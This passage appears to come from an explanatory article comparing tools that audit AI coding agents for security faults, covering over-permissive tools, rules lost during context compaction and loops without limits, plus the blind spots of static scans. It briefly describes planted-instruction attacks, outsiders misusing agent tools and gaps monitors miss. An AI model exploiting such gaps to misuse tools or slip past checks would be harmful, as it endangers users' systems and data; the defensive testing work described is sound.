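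AgentLens found 44 vulnerabilities that it could trigger in five coding agents, and 12 of them have received CVE numbers, which identify publicly known security flaws. It also found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, was also tried on its own three times and found none in one attempt and two in each of the others.

Lv and colleagues also tested Agent Audit. In Langflow, a program for building agents, it found no vulnerabilities that they could confirm, while AgentLens found 11. In Aider, Agent Audit found three and AgentLens found eight. Some of Agent Audit's alerts in Langflow concerned dummy passwords in test files. Agent Audit did much better on the benchmark, where it scored 40 out of 42. However, the new comparison counted only confirmed vulnerabilities, and Lv and colleagues designed AgentLens.

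As with any test that relies on a planted instruction, a failed attack doesn't prove that a path is safe.

### Which faults the tools cover

The tools divide unevenly among the three structural faults:

| Tool | Tools that permit too much | Growing context and lost rules | Loops without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-Scan | No | Flags loops that enlarge the history | Tests whether a limit covers the loop |
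| AgentFlow | Finds prompts that can influence sensitive tools | Shows which agents share memory | Suggested as a future use |
| Agent Audit | Finds unsafe tool code, exposed keys and broad file access | No | Includes a check, but reports no separate results for it |
| Agentproof | Finds sensitive tools that an agent can reach without approval | No | Finds loops with no exit |
| Liu's lint rules | No | No | Find configurations with no stopping mechanism |
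| Flandre and colleagues' rules | Find strong actions with no decision point | Check that a step is connected to the history it needs | No, because runs can't contain cycles |
| AgentLens | Tests whether an outsider can misuse a tool | No | No |

None of these seven tools tests whether a rule survives compaction. The closest check, which looks for connections to history, could confirm that the payment step receives the conversation, but not that a summary of the conversation still includes the $100 rule.

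If the developer listed the agent's rules in a file, a static analysis program could look for those that no code enforces and that the harness keeps only in the conversation. It couldn't find a rule that an employee types during a session, because that rule isn't in the code.

A program would have to run the agent through compaction, as Chen did in simulations, to test what happens to a rule. One run isn't enough, because summaries vary. If a harness loses the rule in 10 percent of summaries, 20 test runs would miss the problem about 12 percent of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>).

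### What the code can't show

Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. IAL-Scan avoids this problem by checking only whether an adequate limit exists. It therefore can't detect whether the agent is making progress. An agent could stay within its limit even if every call it made was useless.

Permissions are often stored outside the code as well. The refund agent's program might contain only this line:

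```python
db = connect(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])
```

The line would be the same whether the database account could only read orders or could delete every table. To check the account's permissions, a program would have to query the service that granted them, as with the PocketOS token.

An agent may also load tools after the scan. An MCP server can send its list of tools when the agent connects, and the list may change from day to day. Some of the risks that AgentFlow missed involved tools that the program attached while running. Xavier and colleagues also warn that their results no longer hold if an agent changes its own workflow, unless the checker examines the new version.

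IAL-Scan and AgentFlow are also limited to Python projects, and AgentFlow works less well on code that doesn't follow a known framework. Either tool may need extra rules to properly analyse an agent with a handwritten harness, like the refund agent.

The tools also differ in speed. Agent Audit scanned 22,000 lines in under a second, IAL-Scan took about half a minute per project, and AgentLens took an average of 40 minutes per agent. A team could run the first two after every code change and AgentLens before each release. But none of these scans would start if an administrator gave the database account more rights without any change to the code, so the team still needs the nightly permission check.
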